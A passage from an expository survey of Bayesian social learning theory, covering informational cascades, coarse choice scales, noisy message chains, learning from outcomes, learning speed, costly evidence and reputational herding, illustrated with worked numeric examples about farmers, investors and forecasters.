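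The hardest requirement is knowing what the speaker had already heard. Suppose one farmer announces 70% and another 84.5%. If the second had heard the first, they have seen two good plots between them, and a listener should be 84.5% confident. If the second had instead inspected two other plots, they have seen three good plots, and the listener should be 92.7% confident. The announcements are the same in both cases, so a listener who wrongly assumes the second case counts one plot twice.

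### Choices that move with beliefs

A finely graded choice can do the work of an announcement. Suppose each farmer decides what share of the land to sow with the new seed. The ideal share is 1 if the seed is good and 0 if it is bad, and the farmer loses the square of the distance from the ideal. A farmer with belief b who sows a share a expects to lose

b(1 - a)² + (1 - b)a²,

which is smallest when a equals b. A farmer who is 84.5% confident therefore sows 84.5% of the land, and the neighbours can work out the belief from the field. Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, studied choices with losses of this kind.

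Ali (2018), in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, calls a decision problem *responsive* if any two different beliefs lead to different best choices. Learning then succeeds with any informative signals, bounded or not, because observers can infer each person's belief from their choice and their signal from that belief. In the opposite case, which includes every finite set of options, the best choice for someone who is certain is also best for someone who is nearly certain. Learning then succeeds exactly when private beliefs are unbounded, as it does with two options.

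Learning can also stop with some continuous choices. Suppose a contract with the seed merchant obliges farmers to sow at least 10% of their land with the new seed. If plots are 70% accurate, learning stops once failed plots outnumber good ones by four. The social belief is then 3.3%, and a good plot would raise the next farmer's belief only to 7.3%, so that farmer sows the minimum either way. If the seed is good, farmers end up sowing the minimum forever with probability 3.4%. If it is bad, they always do, but the minimum is then the right choice. Because the contract sets only a floor, unbounded evidence in favour of the seed would restore learning, even if evidence against it were bounded.

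Ali reports a theorem by Arieli and Mueller-Frank (2017) that if the set of options has no isolated points, all but a negligible set of continuous payoff functions give responsive problems. "Negligible" refers to the space of mathematical functions, so the theorem doesn't show that unresponsive problems are rare in practice. Floors and ceilings are common. For example, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that nobody can drink less than no alcohol at dinner.

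In Banerjee's 1992 model, wrong herds form even though there is a continuum of options. The model is like villagers looking for the one point along a road where a well will strike water. They mark their spots one after another, and nobody digs until all have chosen. Each villager has a tip with probability α. A tip names the right spot with probability β and otherwise a random one. A villager benefits only by choosing exactly the right spot.

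Villagers without a tip copy someone. Suppose the first two have marked the same spot and the third has a tip naming another. The second may have had the same tip as the first, in which case the spot is certainly right, since two random tips never coincide. Or the second may have had no tip and copied. If α and β are both one half, the first spot is 1.5 times as likely to be right as the third villager's own, so the third follows. Everyone after does the same, except a villager whose tip matches a spot that someone has already marked. The probability that nobody ever finds the water, however long the line, is

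(1 - α)(1 - β) / (1 - α(1 - β)),

or one third with these numbers. If the villagers had not watched one another, about a quarter of them would have found it.

A near miss earns no reward, so a villager who is slightly less sure of the popular spot gains nothing by marking a point slightly to one side. Small changes in belief therefore don't show up in choices. Banerjee contrasts this with a model of normally distributed signals and squared losses, in which each choice reveals the evidence behind it and the choices converge to the truth. He also notes that machines come in only a few sizes, which makes fine adjustment harder.

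### Coarse scales and rounded probabilities

People mostly use scales that fall between two options and a continuum, such as shares in quarters or probabilities in whole percentages. Bikhchandani and colleagues gave farmers the squared losses described above but allowed only evenly spaced choices from 0 to 1, so each farmer picks the option nearest to their belief. The survey measures long-run error as the root-mean-square distance between the truth and the choice the line settles on. A line that stays at 50% forever has an error of 0.5.

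With plots that are 70% accurate, the error is 0.5 with three options and less than 0.2 with five. The first farmer's belief after seeing the plot is either 70% or 30%. If farmers can sow only none, half or all of their land, both beliefs are closest to half. Sowing half has an expected loss of 0.25, against 0.30 for following the plot completely, so the first farmer sows half whatever the plot shows, and so does everyone else. With five options, the first farmer sows 75% or 25% of the land, which reveals the plot's result, and later farmers keep learning until one kind of result leads by four.

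The table extends the calculation, with undecided farmers following their own plots.

| Number of options | Step between options | 70% plots: lead at which learning stops | 70% plots: long-run error | 51% plots: long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 points | 2 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 50 points | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 25 points | 4 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 10 points | 5 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 1 point | 8 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

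With 70% plots, the line does worse with three options than with two, because early farmers can choose a safe middle option that hides their evidence.

With 51% plots, Bikhchandani and colleagues found that going from three options to 49 brings no improvement. The 49 options are about 2.1 percentage points apart, and a single plot moves the first farmer's belief only one point from 50%. That is less than half a step, so the first farmer rounds back to 50%, the second learns nothing from this, and every later farmer also states 50%. If farmers can state whole percentages, their stated beliefs do move away from 50%, but they stop at 88% or 12% and are on the wrong side about 12% of the time.

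Rounding can therefore prevent learning when each person's evidence is weak, though it does little harm when the evidence is strong. If people start from even odds and round their beliefs to the nearest ten percentage points, everyone whose evidence is less than 55% accurate reports 50%, and their evidence is lost no matter how many of them there are.

The loss is worse near the ends of the scale, where the same evidence moves a probability by fewer points. A 55% accurate plot moves a farmer's belief from 50% to 55% or 45%, but it moves a belief of 2% only to 2.4% or 1.6%, which both round to 2%. The two beliefs would be easy to tell apart if they were stated as "1 in 41" and "1 in 61".

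These lines stop so abruptly partly because all the plots are equally accurate. If some were more accurate than others, a farmer with a strong result would occasionally move to the next step, and the others would learn from it. But with bounded signals, any finite scale has a top step that no farmer will leave once the group is confident enough.

### Messages that change on the way

Announcements often reach people second-hand or through longer chains. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026) model this as a game of telephone in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*. Many original sources each send "good" or "bad" through a separate chain of people to a single listener, who knows how long the chains are. At each step, "bad" changes to "good" with probability u and "good" to "bad" with probability v, both below one half. A message may also get lost. The source's own evidence counts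 as the first noisy step.

Each step multiplies the difference that the truth makes by 1 - u - v. After T steps, the listener is more likely to hear "good" about a good seed than about a bad one by only

(1 - u - v)^T.

If both error rates are 10%, this difference is 0.8 after one step, 0.33 after five and 0.012 after twenty. A message that has travelled twenty steps is right 50.6% of the time.

A listener who knows u and v can make up for this with more chains. The listener needs on the order of 1/(1 - u - v)^(2T) chains, which is about nine for five steps and 7,500 for twenty. If half the messages are also lost at every step, twenty steps require about eight billion chains.

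Jackson and colleagues cite a study of online memes to illustrate how much messages change in practice. People reposted one meme more than 470,000 times, with a mutation rate of about 11%. Most of these changes probably don't alter the meaning, so messages should reverse less often than that.

Hearing from more chains stops helping if the listener is even slightly unsure how the two error rates compare. Suppose the listener hears from infinitely many chains of twenty steps, and 50.58% of the messages are "good". A good seed would produce this share if both error rates were 10%, but so would a bad seed if "bad" turned into "good" 10.23% of the time and "good" into "bad" 9.77% of the time. Unless the listener can rule out such a small bias, they cannot tell from the messages whether the seed was good or bad.

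Jackson and colleagues prove that if the listener's uncertainty about the relative error rates is spread continuously over some range, however narrow, the listener's belief returns to where it started as the chains grow longer, no matter how many sources there are. This failure resembles confounded learning, since two explanations fit the same observations. But confounded learning arises only at particular social beliefs, while this failure occurs at essentially any starting belief once the sources are far enough away.

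If people pass on good news more readily than bad, the number of messages that arrive is itself evidence, but slight uncertainty about the relative error rates overwhelms that evidence too. Listeners can learn more if they receive messages from several distances and know how far each one travelled, because they can infer how the noise works from how the messages change with distance.

The theorem's practical importance depends on how long real chains are. After five steps, a bad seed could produce the same mix of messages as a good one passed on with 10% error rates only if "bad" turned into "good" at least 19.6% of the time at each step, and a listener with a rough idea of the noise could dismiss that possibility. People close to the sources can therefore learn the truth while people far away learn almost nothing, even if they all start with the same beliefs and reason perfectly. Jackson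 and colleagues offer this as an explanation for lasting disagreements about facts, such as one between a health scientist and a member of the public far from the source over whether avocados are good for cholesterol.

### Seeing results but not choices

A farmer may see how well a neighbour's crop did without knowing how the neighbour planted it. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, study people who choose in sequence and see every earlier outcome but none of the earlier choices. The model has two states, two choices and two outcomes, and an outcome is informative about the state to anyone who knows which choice led to it.

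A cascade does not stop learning in this model. If everyone is known to plant the same way regardless of their private evidence, each harvest provides evidence about that method, and later farmers keep learning from it. Learning can stop only when nobody can tell how the others are planting.

In *match confounding*, a given outcome is more likely when the choice is right. Suppose one of two planting methods suits the local soil, and a crop succeeds 75% of the time with the right method and 25% with the wrong one. If the social belief is at even odds and private evidence leads 62.5% of farmers to the right method, 56.25% of crops succeed, whichever method is right. The harvests therefore give no information about which method is right, so the social belief stays at even odds and later harvests are equally uninformative.

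Whether a line is drawn into this state depends on how good the private evidence is. In Danenberg and Wolitzky's example, private beliefs are spread over a range centred on 50%. If the range is 25% to 75% and the social belief has drifted slightly from even odds, a success multiplies its distance from even odds by 1.9, while a failure cuts that distance to a seventh and moves the belief to the other side. The distance shrinks by a geometric average of about 39% with each farmer. If the range is only 40% to 60%, a success multiplies the distance by 3.4 and a failure by 1.6, so the belief moves away from even odds either way.

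Farmers with weak evidence follow the crowd. When the social belief leans slightly towards one method, most of them choose it, so their neighbours can guess what they planted and learn from the harvest. Farmers with good evidence keep following that evidence, so their neighbours can't tell whether a good harvest came from the right choice or a lucky wrong one.

The switch comes when private beliefs range from about 30% to 70%. With a narrower range, everyone eventually chooses correctly from almost any starting belief, except that a line starting at exactly even odds never moves. With a slightly wider range, a line that starts close to even odds will probably get stuck, with only about 60% of farmers choosing correctly. Better evidence widens the range further and raises this figure, to 75% at the widest range in the example, because farmers rely less on one another.

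*Oppositional confounding* occurs when the state and the choice push the outcome in opposite directions and the choice has the larger effect. Danenberg and Wolitzky's example is vaccination, which is worthwhile only if a disease is highly infectious. The table gives the chance that a child falls ill, using their numbers.

| | Disease highly infectious | Disease less infectious |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 20% | 10% |
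| Not vaccinated | 90% | 80% |

Suppose parents' private information leads 64.3% of them to vaccinate if the disease is highly infectious and 50% if it is not. Then 45% of children fall ill in both cases, and a parent who sees only the illness learns nothing. This happens only if the two vaccination rates differ by about 14.3 percentage points, which requires reasonably good private information. If parents' private beliefs stay between about 36% and 64%, the rates never differ by enough, and learning succeeds from any starting belief. With a wider range, learning stops permanently from some starting beliefs. Accuracy in those cases is about 57% when the range is just past the threshold and 93% when it is widest.

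Danenberg and Wolitzky prove, under mild technical conditions, that in both kinds of confounding, learning succeeds from almost all starting beliefs when private signals are noisy enough and fails from a range of starting beliefs when they are precise enough. Stronger evidence usually helps learning, but here it can prevent it. For example, with normally distributed signals, a line that sees choices always learns, while a line that sees only outcomes can fail if the signals are too precise. They suggest that personalised news could make learning fail in this way. It is easy to estimate how many parents vaccinate when they all receive the same public health information, but much harder when each has a separate source.

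The result depends heavily on there being only two outcomes. With three or more, confounding happens only by coincidence, for the same reason that a third option usually prevents it among hill and valley farmers. Farmers who can see how large a neighbour's harvest was, not just whether it succeeded, should therefore avoid confounding. More detail doesn't help if it all stems from a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a child has measles, which can cause any of several symptoms.

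Whether people see the outcomes in order also matters. In an earlier model by Wolitzky (2018), a large population acts in each period and people see unordered samples of past outcomes. In a case of that model much like the vaccination example, precise private signals help learning and noisy ones prevent it. In the sequential model, precise signals harm learning because they make it hard to infer what predecessors chose, which people could work out for every predecessor if nobody had private signals.

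## How fast the truth is reached

The theorems on asymptotic learning concern an endless line of farmers. Real lines are finite, so a guarantee that farmers will eventually learn is of little use if the last farmer chooses before that happens.

### Why each further choice adds less

Suppose everyone sees all earlier choices, private beliefs are unbounded and a long run of farmers has adopted the seed. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that each further adoption then raises the social log-likelihood ratio by almost exactly the probability that a farmer would have rejected the seed if it were bad. That probability shrinks as the herd grows, so each adoption adds less evidence. *Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) gives the same explanation for slow social learning.

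If farmers could see one another's plots, the ratio would grow in proportion to their number, n. When they see only one another's choices, it grows more slowly, whatever the signals. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that for some signals its growth can still come as close to proportional as one likes, for example at least as fast as n/log n.

Normally distributed signals come nowhere near that. If the average scores of good and bad seeds are d standard deviations apart, each visible plot adds d²/2 to the ratio on average. With only choices visible, the ratio after n farmers approaches

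d√(2 log n).

The table uses d = 1 and compares these scores with the second kind of plot, whose densities are 2s and 2 - 2s. The choice columns are for an unbroken run of adoptions, and the plot columns give the average when the seed is good.

| Farmers so far | Normal scores: formula for choices | Normal scores: exact value for choices | Normal scores: plots visible | Second kind: choices | Second kind: plots visible |
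|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 50 | 5.3 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 5,000 | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 500,000 | 14.5 | 1,000,000 |

When scores are normally distributed, a million adoptions in a row give about as much information as eleven visible plots. The first hundred adoptions bring the social belief to 96%, and the full million bring it to 99.6%. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also show that the nth farmer's chance of error falls hardly faster than 1/n, whereas it would fall exponentially if plots were visible.

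### Waiting for the first correct choice

Another way to measure speed is to ask how long a line that starts out wrong takes to produce its first correct choice. Suppose the seed is good, and let F(q) be the probability that a farmer's private belief in it is at most q. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, proved that the expected wait is finite if and only if the integral

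∫ dq / (1 - F(q)), taken from 0 to 1,

is finite. When everyone sees the whole line and the signals treat the two states symmetrically, the same condition decides whether the expected total number of wrong choices is finite.

The integral comes from following a run of wrong choices. Suppose everyone so far has rejected the good seed, and the social belief that it is bad has reached q.

1. The next farmer adopts only with a private belief above q, which has probability 1 - F(q).
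2. If that farmer rejects too, the remaining doubt, 1 - q, shrinks by roughly the fraction 1 - F(q). The number of farmers it takes to move the belief a small step past q is therefore proportional to 1/((1 - q)(1 - F(q))).
3. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a wrong run lasts until the belief reaches q is roughly proportional to 1 - q.
4. Multiplying the last two quantities cancels 1 - q and leaves 1/(1 - F(q)). Adding this up over all values of q gives the expected wait, apart from a constant factor.

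For the second kind of plot, F(q) is q² when the seed is good. The integral up to q is half the logarithm of (1 + q)/(1 - q), which grows without limit as q approaches 1, so the expected wait is infinite. Rosenberg and Vieille's supplement gives the exact chance that the first n farmers are all wrong, which is close to 1/(πn). This chance is 25% for one farmer, 3.1% for ten and 0.32% for a hundred. These chances fall to zero too slowly for their sum to be finite.

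Near-conclusive plots become more common if the score has density (2/π)√(s/(1 - s)) when the seed is good and (2/π)√((1 - s)/s) when it is bad. The private belief is again s, but with a good seed it exceeds 0.9999 in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the second kind of plot. Near q = 1, 1 - F(q) is about (4/π)√(1 - q), which shrinks slowly enough for the integral to converge to about 1.7, so the expected wait is finite.

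Both examples belong to a family of distributions with a *tail exponent*, α. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) uses this exponent to describe how rare strong evidence is. The chance of a private belief within a small distance x of certainty is proportional to x^α, so a larger α means that strong evidence is rarer. The wait is finite if α is below 1 and infinite otherwise. The thicker-tailed plot has an exponent of 1/2, so its wait is finite, while the second kind has an exponent of exactly 1, so its wait is infinite. The wait is also infinite for normal signals with different means, because their tails fall faster than any power of x.

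When every choice so far has been correct, the remaining doubt falls as n^(-1/α). With α = 1/2 it falls as 1/n², so Chamley's finding, reported by Vives, that doubt can fall no faster than 1/n cannot hold for all unbounded signals. The thicker-tailed plot is a counterexample to Sørensen's 1996 conjecture that the expected number of wrong choices is always infinite.

### What an infinite wait means in practice

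An infinite average wait can matter little in practice. With the second kind of plot, the average wait for the first correct choice is only about 5.5 farmers if one stops counting at the millionth farmer. The full average is infinite because of extremely long waits that almost never happen.

With normal scores one standard deviation apart, the average number of wrong choices is also infinite, but long waits are much more common. About one bad seed in 500 is adopted by all of the first million farmers, and those cases alone add about 1,900 to the average.

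A finite expected wait can also be too long to be useful. In the earlier line, one plot in a million was of the second kind and the rest were of the first. If the rare plots have the thicker tail instead, the integral is finite and the line meets Rosenberg and Vieille's condition, but the expected wait for the first correct choice is over 200,000 farmers. The condition depends only on how the tail behaves very close to certainty, and a finite line may never reach that region.

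Mistakes can continue after the first correct choice, so Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also study the time until the last wrong choice. They prove that, with any signals, the chance of n or more switches between right and wrong choices falls exponentially in n. A long delay therefore requires at least one long run of identical choices. With normal signals, such runs are likely enough that the expected time to the last mistake is infinite. If the chance of a private log-likelihood ratio beyond x falls only as a power of x, long runs are very unlikely and the expected time is finite.

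### Hiding choices and paying dissenters

Brandl and colleagues prove that when α is at least 1, a planner trying to speed up learning cannot make the expected number of mistakes finite with any rule for disclosing past choices to farmers. Precise information keeps the current farmer from making a mistake, but it also leads that farmer to ignore the plot, so later farmers learn little from the choice. Vague information makes the current farmer more likely to make a mistake, but later farmers learn more from the choice.

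Hiding choices can still reduce mistakes. In one example, nearly all signals are two-thirds accurate and a few are conclusive. Concealing the first person's choice from the second cuts the chance of an initial wrong herd from about 1/3 to about 7/27, because the first two choices then reveal two independent signals.

The planner could also pay farmers to go against the herd, so that more of them act on contrary evidence. But a farmer who conforms despite the offer gives even stronger evidence for the herd's choice, so the next offer has to be larger. Brandl and colleagues show that the planner must offer infinitely many farmers close to the full value of a correct choice. But hardly any farmers accept, so the expected total payment can be as small as the planner likes. The promise is hard to make credible, because a planner with a limited budget could not honour all the offers if farmers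 accepted them.

Brandl and colleagues trace inefficient learning to incentives, because a planner who could tell people how much weight to give their private information could make learning efficient. Arieli and colleagues find that learning is also efficient without a planner when people slightly underrate one another's information.

### Seeing one person, or seeing through noise

Rosenberg and Vieille found that, under mild conditions on the signals, the expected number of mistakes is finite when each farmer sees only the previous choice if and only if it is finite when each sees all earlier choices. With the second kind of plot, the nth farmer who sees only the previous choice is wrong with probability close to 1/n. The expected number of mistakes is therefore infinite, though on average only about 12 of the first million farmers choose wrongly. The expected wait for the first correct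 choice is finite here, so the two measures of speed no longer agree.

Learning is much slower when each person observes a random predecessor instead of the most recent one. In *Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks*, Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues (2009) calculated that, with the same distribution of private signals, the nth person's probability of error falls only as 1/log n when predecessors are sampled at random.

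| Farmer's position | Error rate, sees the previous farmer | Error rate, sees a random predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.3% |

The chain brings the error rate below 1% before the hundredth farmer. Random sampling meets every condition for asymptotic learning, but it would need about 10^41 farmers to reach that rate. Lobel and colleagues explain that random sampling keeps drawing the same early people, so new evidence spreads slowly. Rosenberg and Vieille's supplement shows that better signals cannot fully solve this, because the expected number of mistakes under random sampling is infinite for every signal distribution they consider.

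Finely graded choices, such as what share of the land to sow, avoid the problem only if others can see them exactly. Vives (1993), in *How Fast do Rational Agents Learn?*, studied a market in which traders learn from prices that reflect other traders' information imperfectly. The precision of their knowledge, which is one divided by the variance of their beliefs, grows only as the cube root of the number of trading periods.

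If public information has precision T, a person gives their own signal a weight of roughly 1/T. Noise of a fixed size then hides most of the signal's effect on the choice, so the choice adds only about 1/T² to the public precision. At that rate, precision grows as the cube root of the number of observations. Doubling it therefore takes eight times as many observations, compared with twice as many if the signals themselves were visible.

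Averages can also slow learning. *Inertia in Social Learning from a Summary Statistic* (Larson, 2011) studies people who see only a summary of past actions, and so cannot correct for the influence of early choices on later ones. Precision grows in proportion to n if old actions drop out of the summary quickly, but only as log n if they remain in it for long. When the same people choose repeatedly, larger groups may not learn faster either. In the experiment reported in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), they did so only if members could see one another's signals.

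### A deadline for learning

Unbounded beliefs alone do not limit how long learning takes, because strong signals can be arbitrarily rare. Kavaler gives a condition that does limit it. After an unbroken run of k correct choices, the chance that the next farmer breaks the run must differ between the two states by more than ψ/(k + 1)^ν for every k, where ψ and ν are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. Then, for any tolerated risk of failure, there is a position in the line after which everyone chooses correctly, except with at most that risk. This position is the same for all signals that meet the condition with the same ψ and ν.

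With ψ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, for example, 10,000 correct choices in a row would cut the odds of error to below about one in 400 million. But signals with a tail exponent never meet the condition, because the gap eventually falls as 1/(αk), which is too fast for any ν below 1. This includes the thicker-tailed plot, even though its expected wait is finite. Signals whose log-likelihood ratios have power-law tails can meet the condition, but they produce near-conclusive evidence far more often.

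### When slow learning looks like none

Vives describes a model by Gale in which a run of identical choices quickly becomes hard to break. Each investor has a signal spread evenly between -1 and 1, and a project pays the sum of all the signals. The first investor invests if their signal is above zero. If they invest, the second needs only a signal above -1/2, and if both invest, the third needs only a signal above -3/4. After ten investments in a row, the next person declines only with a signal below -0.999, which has a probability of one in 2,048. No cascade has started, but an onlooker would probably see only further investment.

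Gale remarked that very slow learning may look like learning that has stopped, and this is even more true for the normal scores in the table. Suppose a million farmers have adopted a bad seed. The next farmer rejects it with probability one in five million, and about forty million more must choose before there is a 50% chance that at least one of them has rejected it. The theorem implies that this herd will break, but an observer could not distinguish it from a permanent one.

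The two cases can still differ in how much an onlooker should trust the herd. After a million adoptions in a row, the onlooker should be 99.6% confident that the herd is right with the normal scores, but only 75% confident with the first kind of plot. An onlooker who did not know which kind of evidence the farmers had would gain little from watching the same herd for longer, and much more from checking how often earlier herds had turned out to be right.

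## Incentives to gather evidence and to report it

So far, every farmer has had a free trial plot and has made whichever choice looked best given its results. Real trials take time and money, and people whose careers depend on their judgement may choose what makes them look good over what they believe is best. Either problem can stop a group from learning, even when private beliefs are unbounded.

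### Evidence that is not worth its price

Suppose a farmer sees a social belief of 0.95 and could run a plot that is 70% accurate. A good result would raise the belief to 0.978, and a bad one would lower it to 0.891. The farmer would adopt either way, so the plot is worth nothing. It would have to be more than 95% accurate to have any value. A plot that is 97% accurate would add two percentage points to the farmer's chance of being right, and even conclusive proof would add only five.

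Charging for plots can stop learning long before beliefs get that high. Suppose each plot costs 0.05 and a correct choice is worth 1. The first farmer pays, because the plot raises the chance of being right from 50% to 70%. If the first farmer adopts, the second starts with a social belief of 0.7. A failed plot would only lower that belief to 0.5, where adopting is still as good as rejecting. The second farmer therefore has no reason to pay for a plot and copies the first, as does everyone later. The farmers end up being right 70% of the time, compared with 75% when plots were free. Charging for plots makes farmers less accurate, whereas charging them to watch others could make them more accurate.

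Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) ran an experiment on a game of this kind, in which the theory also predicts that only the first player will pay for a signal. According to Vives's *Information and Learning in Markets* (2009), players bought too many signals, which the experimenters attributed to limits on how far people reason about one another.

With the second kind of plot, private beliefs are unbounded, and the line is certain to learn if plots are free but not if farmers have to pay for them. When the social belief q is at least one half, a farmer gains (1 - q)² from having a plot, which is 0.25 at even odds, 0.01 at a belief of 0.9 and 0.0001 at 0.99. At a price of 0.01, farmers stop buying plots once the social belief in either choice reaches 0.9, and the line ends up on the wrong choice between 8% and 10% of the time.

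The condition for learning must therefore account for the cost of evidence as well as its strength. *Herding with costly information* (Ali 2018) lets this cost vary from person to person. With a finite set of options, learning occurs if and only if, at every cost above zero, some share of people can get evidence strong enough to overturn any social belief short of certainty. Neither strong evidence that always has some minimum cost nor weak evidence that is free is enough. In the first case, even conclusive proof is worth no more than the chance that the herd is wrong, so once that chance falls below the minimum cost, nobody gathers evidence and the social belief stops changing.

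A few people with very low costs are enough for learning in the limit, but learning can be slow if they are rare. Suppose that farmers' costs for the second kind of plot are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. At a social belief of 0.95, only 2.5% of farmers buy one, and at 0.99 only 0.1% do. After a thousand adoptions in a row, the social belief is about 0.974, compared with 0.9995 when plots are free. After a million, it is only 0.997.

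Weaker evidence is enough if people can adjust their choices finely. A farmer who decides what share of the land to sow, with squared losses as before, gains 0.0017 from a 70% accurate plot at a social belief of 0.95. A farmer choosing between two options would gain nothing from it. When choices respond to small changes in belief, as the first farmer's do, Ali proves that learning requires only that, at every price above zero, some people can get an informative signal, however weak. Trading in a financial market can be responsive in this sense even if each trader can only buy, sell or do nothing. The market price moves with the social belief, so a slight private reason to disagree with it can still make a trade worthwhile.

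### When everyone faces the same costs

Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, study people who face the same costs and choose how precise their evidence is. In each period, a new generation tries to predict a number. They see a noisy average of past predictions, and each can buy a private signal with normally distributed errors. Each person tries to minimize the sum of their squared prediction error and their spending on the signal.

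If public information has precision T, a small amount of private precision reduces the expected squared error by about 1/T² per unit. Nobody buys private precision once this benefit no longer exceeds the cost per unit. If each unit costs 0.01, buying stops when T reaches 10. Burguet and Vives prove that public precision grows without limit if and only if the marginal cost of private precision starts at zero. Normal signals are unbounded, so only the cost of precision can prevent learning here.

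Even when the condition holds, the cost of private signals slows learning. If this cost rises with the square of the signal's precision, Vives's formula implies that public precision grows only as the seventh root of the number of generations. Doubling public precision then takes 128 times as many generations, compared with eight times as many when private signals are free.

### Trying options one at a time

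In *Social Learning with Costly Search*, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2016) model people who see what others have chosen and then test the options one by one. A test reveals exactly how good that option is but nothing about the rest. The first test is free, each further test has a cost that varies between people, and people can choose only an option they have tested. Learning occurs if and only if search costs are not bounded away from zero, meaning that costs below any given positive level occur with positive probability.

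Suppose two seeds, A and B, each have a quality drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first farmer tries A and finds that its quality is 0.8. B has a 20% chance of being better, by 0.1 on average, so the expected gain from trying it as well is 0.02. If trying B costs every farmer more than that, nobody ever tries it, even though it is the better seed in a fifth of such cases.

If testing costs are close to zero for some farmers, someone will eventually try B with probability one. Each farmer who plants A makes later farmers less inclined to test B, because an earlier farmer may already have tried it and gone back to A. But as long as there is a real chance that nobody has tried B, testing it is still worthwhile for farmers with the lowest costs. With two options, Mueller-Frank and Pai find that the nth farmer's chance of error falls roughly as 1/n when n is large.

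In an earlier version of their paper, Mueller-Frank and Pai argue that their condition is easier to check than the usual one, because economists can estimate search costs from purchase data, while the strength of private signals is hard to observe. This is an advantage for applied work. But as with signals, the theorem depends on the extreme end of the distribution, so a minimum cost of one cent leads to a different conclusion from a minimum cost of zero.

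### Free-riding

A farmer who runs a plot pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to those who watch. In the earlier example, plots are 70% accurate and cost 0.05 each. If ten farmers after the first also bought plots and followed them, the extra cost would be 0.5, or half the value of one correct choice. Later farmers could then follow the majority of the eleven and be right 92% of the time instead of 70%. Among the next thousand farmers, that would add about 220 correct choices. But none of the ten has any reason to pay, because nobody rewards them for what others learn from their choices.

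Removing all of the remaining ignorance isn't worth the price. Ali compares the line of farmers with a planner who sees every result and cares about all the farmers, though somewhat less about later ones. If each farmer counts 1% less than the one before, conclusive proof is worth at most 100 times the chance that the herd is wrong. At a price of 0.05, even this planner would buy nothing once the social belief passed 99.95%, whereas the farmers stop buying at 70%. When weak evidence is free and strong evidence has a substantial minimum price, the planner learns the truth by accumulating weak results, but farmers with two options can stop learning before they find the truth.

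Burguet and Vives likewise find that people gather too little private information, and that giving people more public information can leave later generations worse off. For example, suppose private precision costs 0.01 per unit and the noise in the public average has a precision of 20. People who start with a public precision of 1 buy 9 units each, rely heavily on their own signals and leave the next generation with a public precision of 17.2. People who start with 5 buy only 5 units each, rely more on public information and leave a precision of 10. Later generations buy nothing in either case, so starting with more public information leads to permanently worse predictions.

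### Agreeing in order to look competent

When people free-ride, they never gather the missing evidence, so asking everyone to announce a probability would reveal nothing new. People may also have evidence and keep it to themselves. In *reputational herding*, they agree with others to look competent, regardless of their own evidence. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that this can be rational for managers who care about their standing in the labour market, even though it wastes information that would be useful to others.

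In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each may be able or not, and neither knows which. In this example, the two are equally likely. An able manager's signal about the investment is right 80% of the time, and an unable manager's is right half the time. The investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the labour market eventually learns which. Able managers tend to get the same signal, and the example assumes that two able managers always do. An unable manager's signal is independent of anyone else's.

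The first manager gets a good signal and invests. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels the first, so the second manager considers the investment equally likely to be good or bad. The table gives the probability the market would assign to the second manager being able if it took that manager's choice as a sincere report of the signal.

| Second manager's choice | Investment turns out good | Investment turns out bad | Average at even odds |
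|---|---|---|---|
| Invests, like the first | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Declines | 13% | 53% | 33% |

The second manager does much better by investing, as the first did. Two able managers would have agreed, so disagreement shows that at least one of them is not able. A dissenter who turns out to be wrong is the obvious one to suspect of lacking ability, and one who turns out to be right gains little. A manager who is wrong together with the first loses only a few points, because two able managers could have received the same misleading signal.

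The second manager therefore invests regardless of the signal. The market comes to expect this and learns nothing about the manager from the choice, so the manager's reputation stays at 50%. That is still better than the 33% that a manager with a bad signal would have after declining. Anyone who decides third also learns nothing from the second manager's choice, as in a cascade.

If able managers' signals were independent, a second manager with a bad signal would expect a reputation of 45% from either investing or declining. Scharfstein and Stein concluded from such ties that reputational herding requires correlated signals. A comment on their paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) shows that, in this model, the tie occurs only at particular starting odds. If the investment is initially 60% likely to be good, a second manager with a contrary signal can expect a reputation of 48% from investing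 and 42% from declining, even when signals are independent. The manager backs the likelier outcome because being right makes a manager look able.

This can harm the owner of the money. Suppose a good investment gains 1 and a bad one loses 2. With a 60% chance of a good investment, the average return is a loss of 0.2, so an owner who knew both signals would decline. The manager invests anyway, because reputation depends on being right, not on how much a mistake costs. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that concern for reputation can lead a manager to reveal a private signal when an owner deciding alone would follow the previous investor.

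### Forecasters who play safe and forecasters who exaggerate

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that wanting to seem well informed makes it harder for forecasters to share what they know, even though being able to report a number should help. This happens even with a single forecaster, who has nobody to copy.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster's private signal points to 6%. If the signal and the public information are equally precise, the honest forecast is halfway between them, at 4%. A market that expected honesty would infer from this forecast that the signal was 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of 4% and will look best if the signal seems to have been close to the outcome. The forecaster therefore wants the market to infer a signal of 4%, and can achieve this by forecasting 3%.

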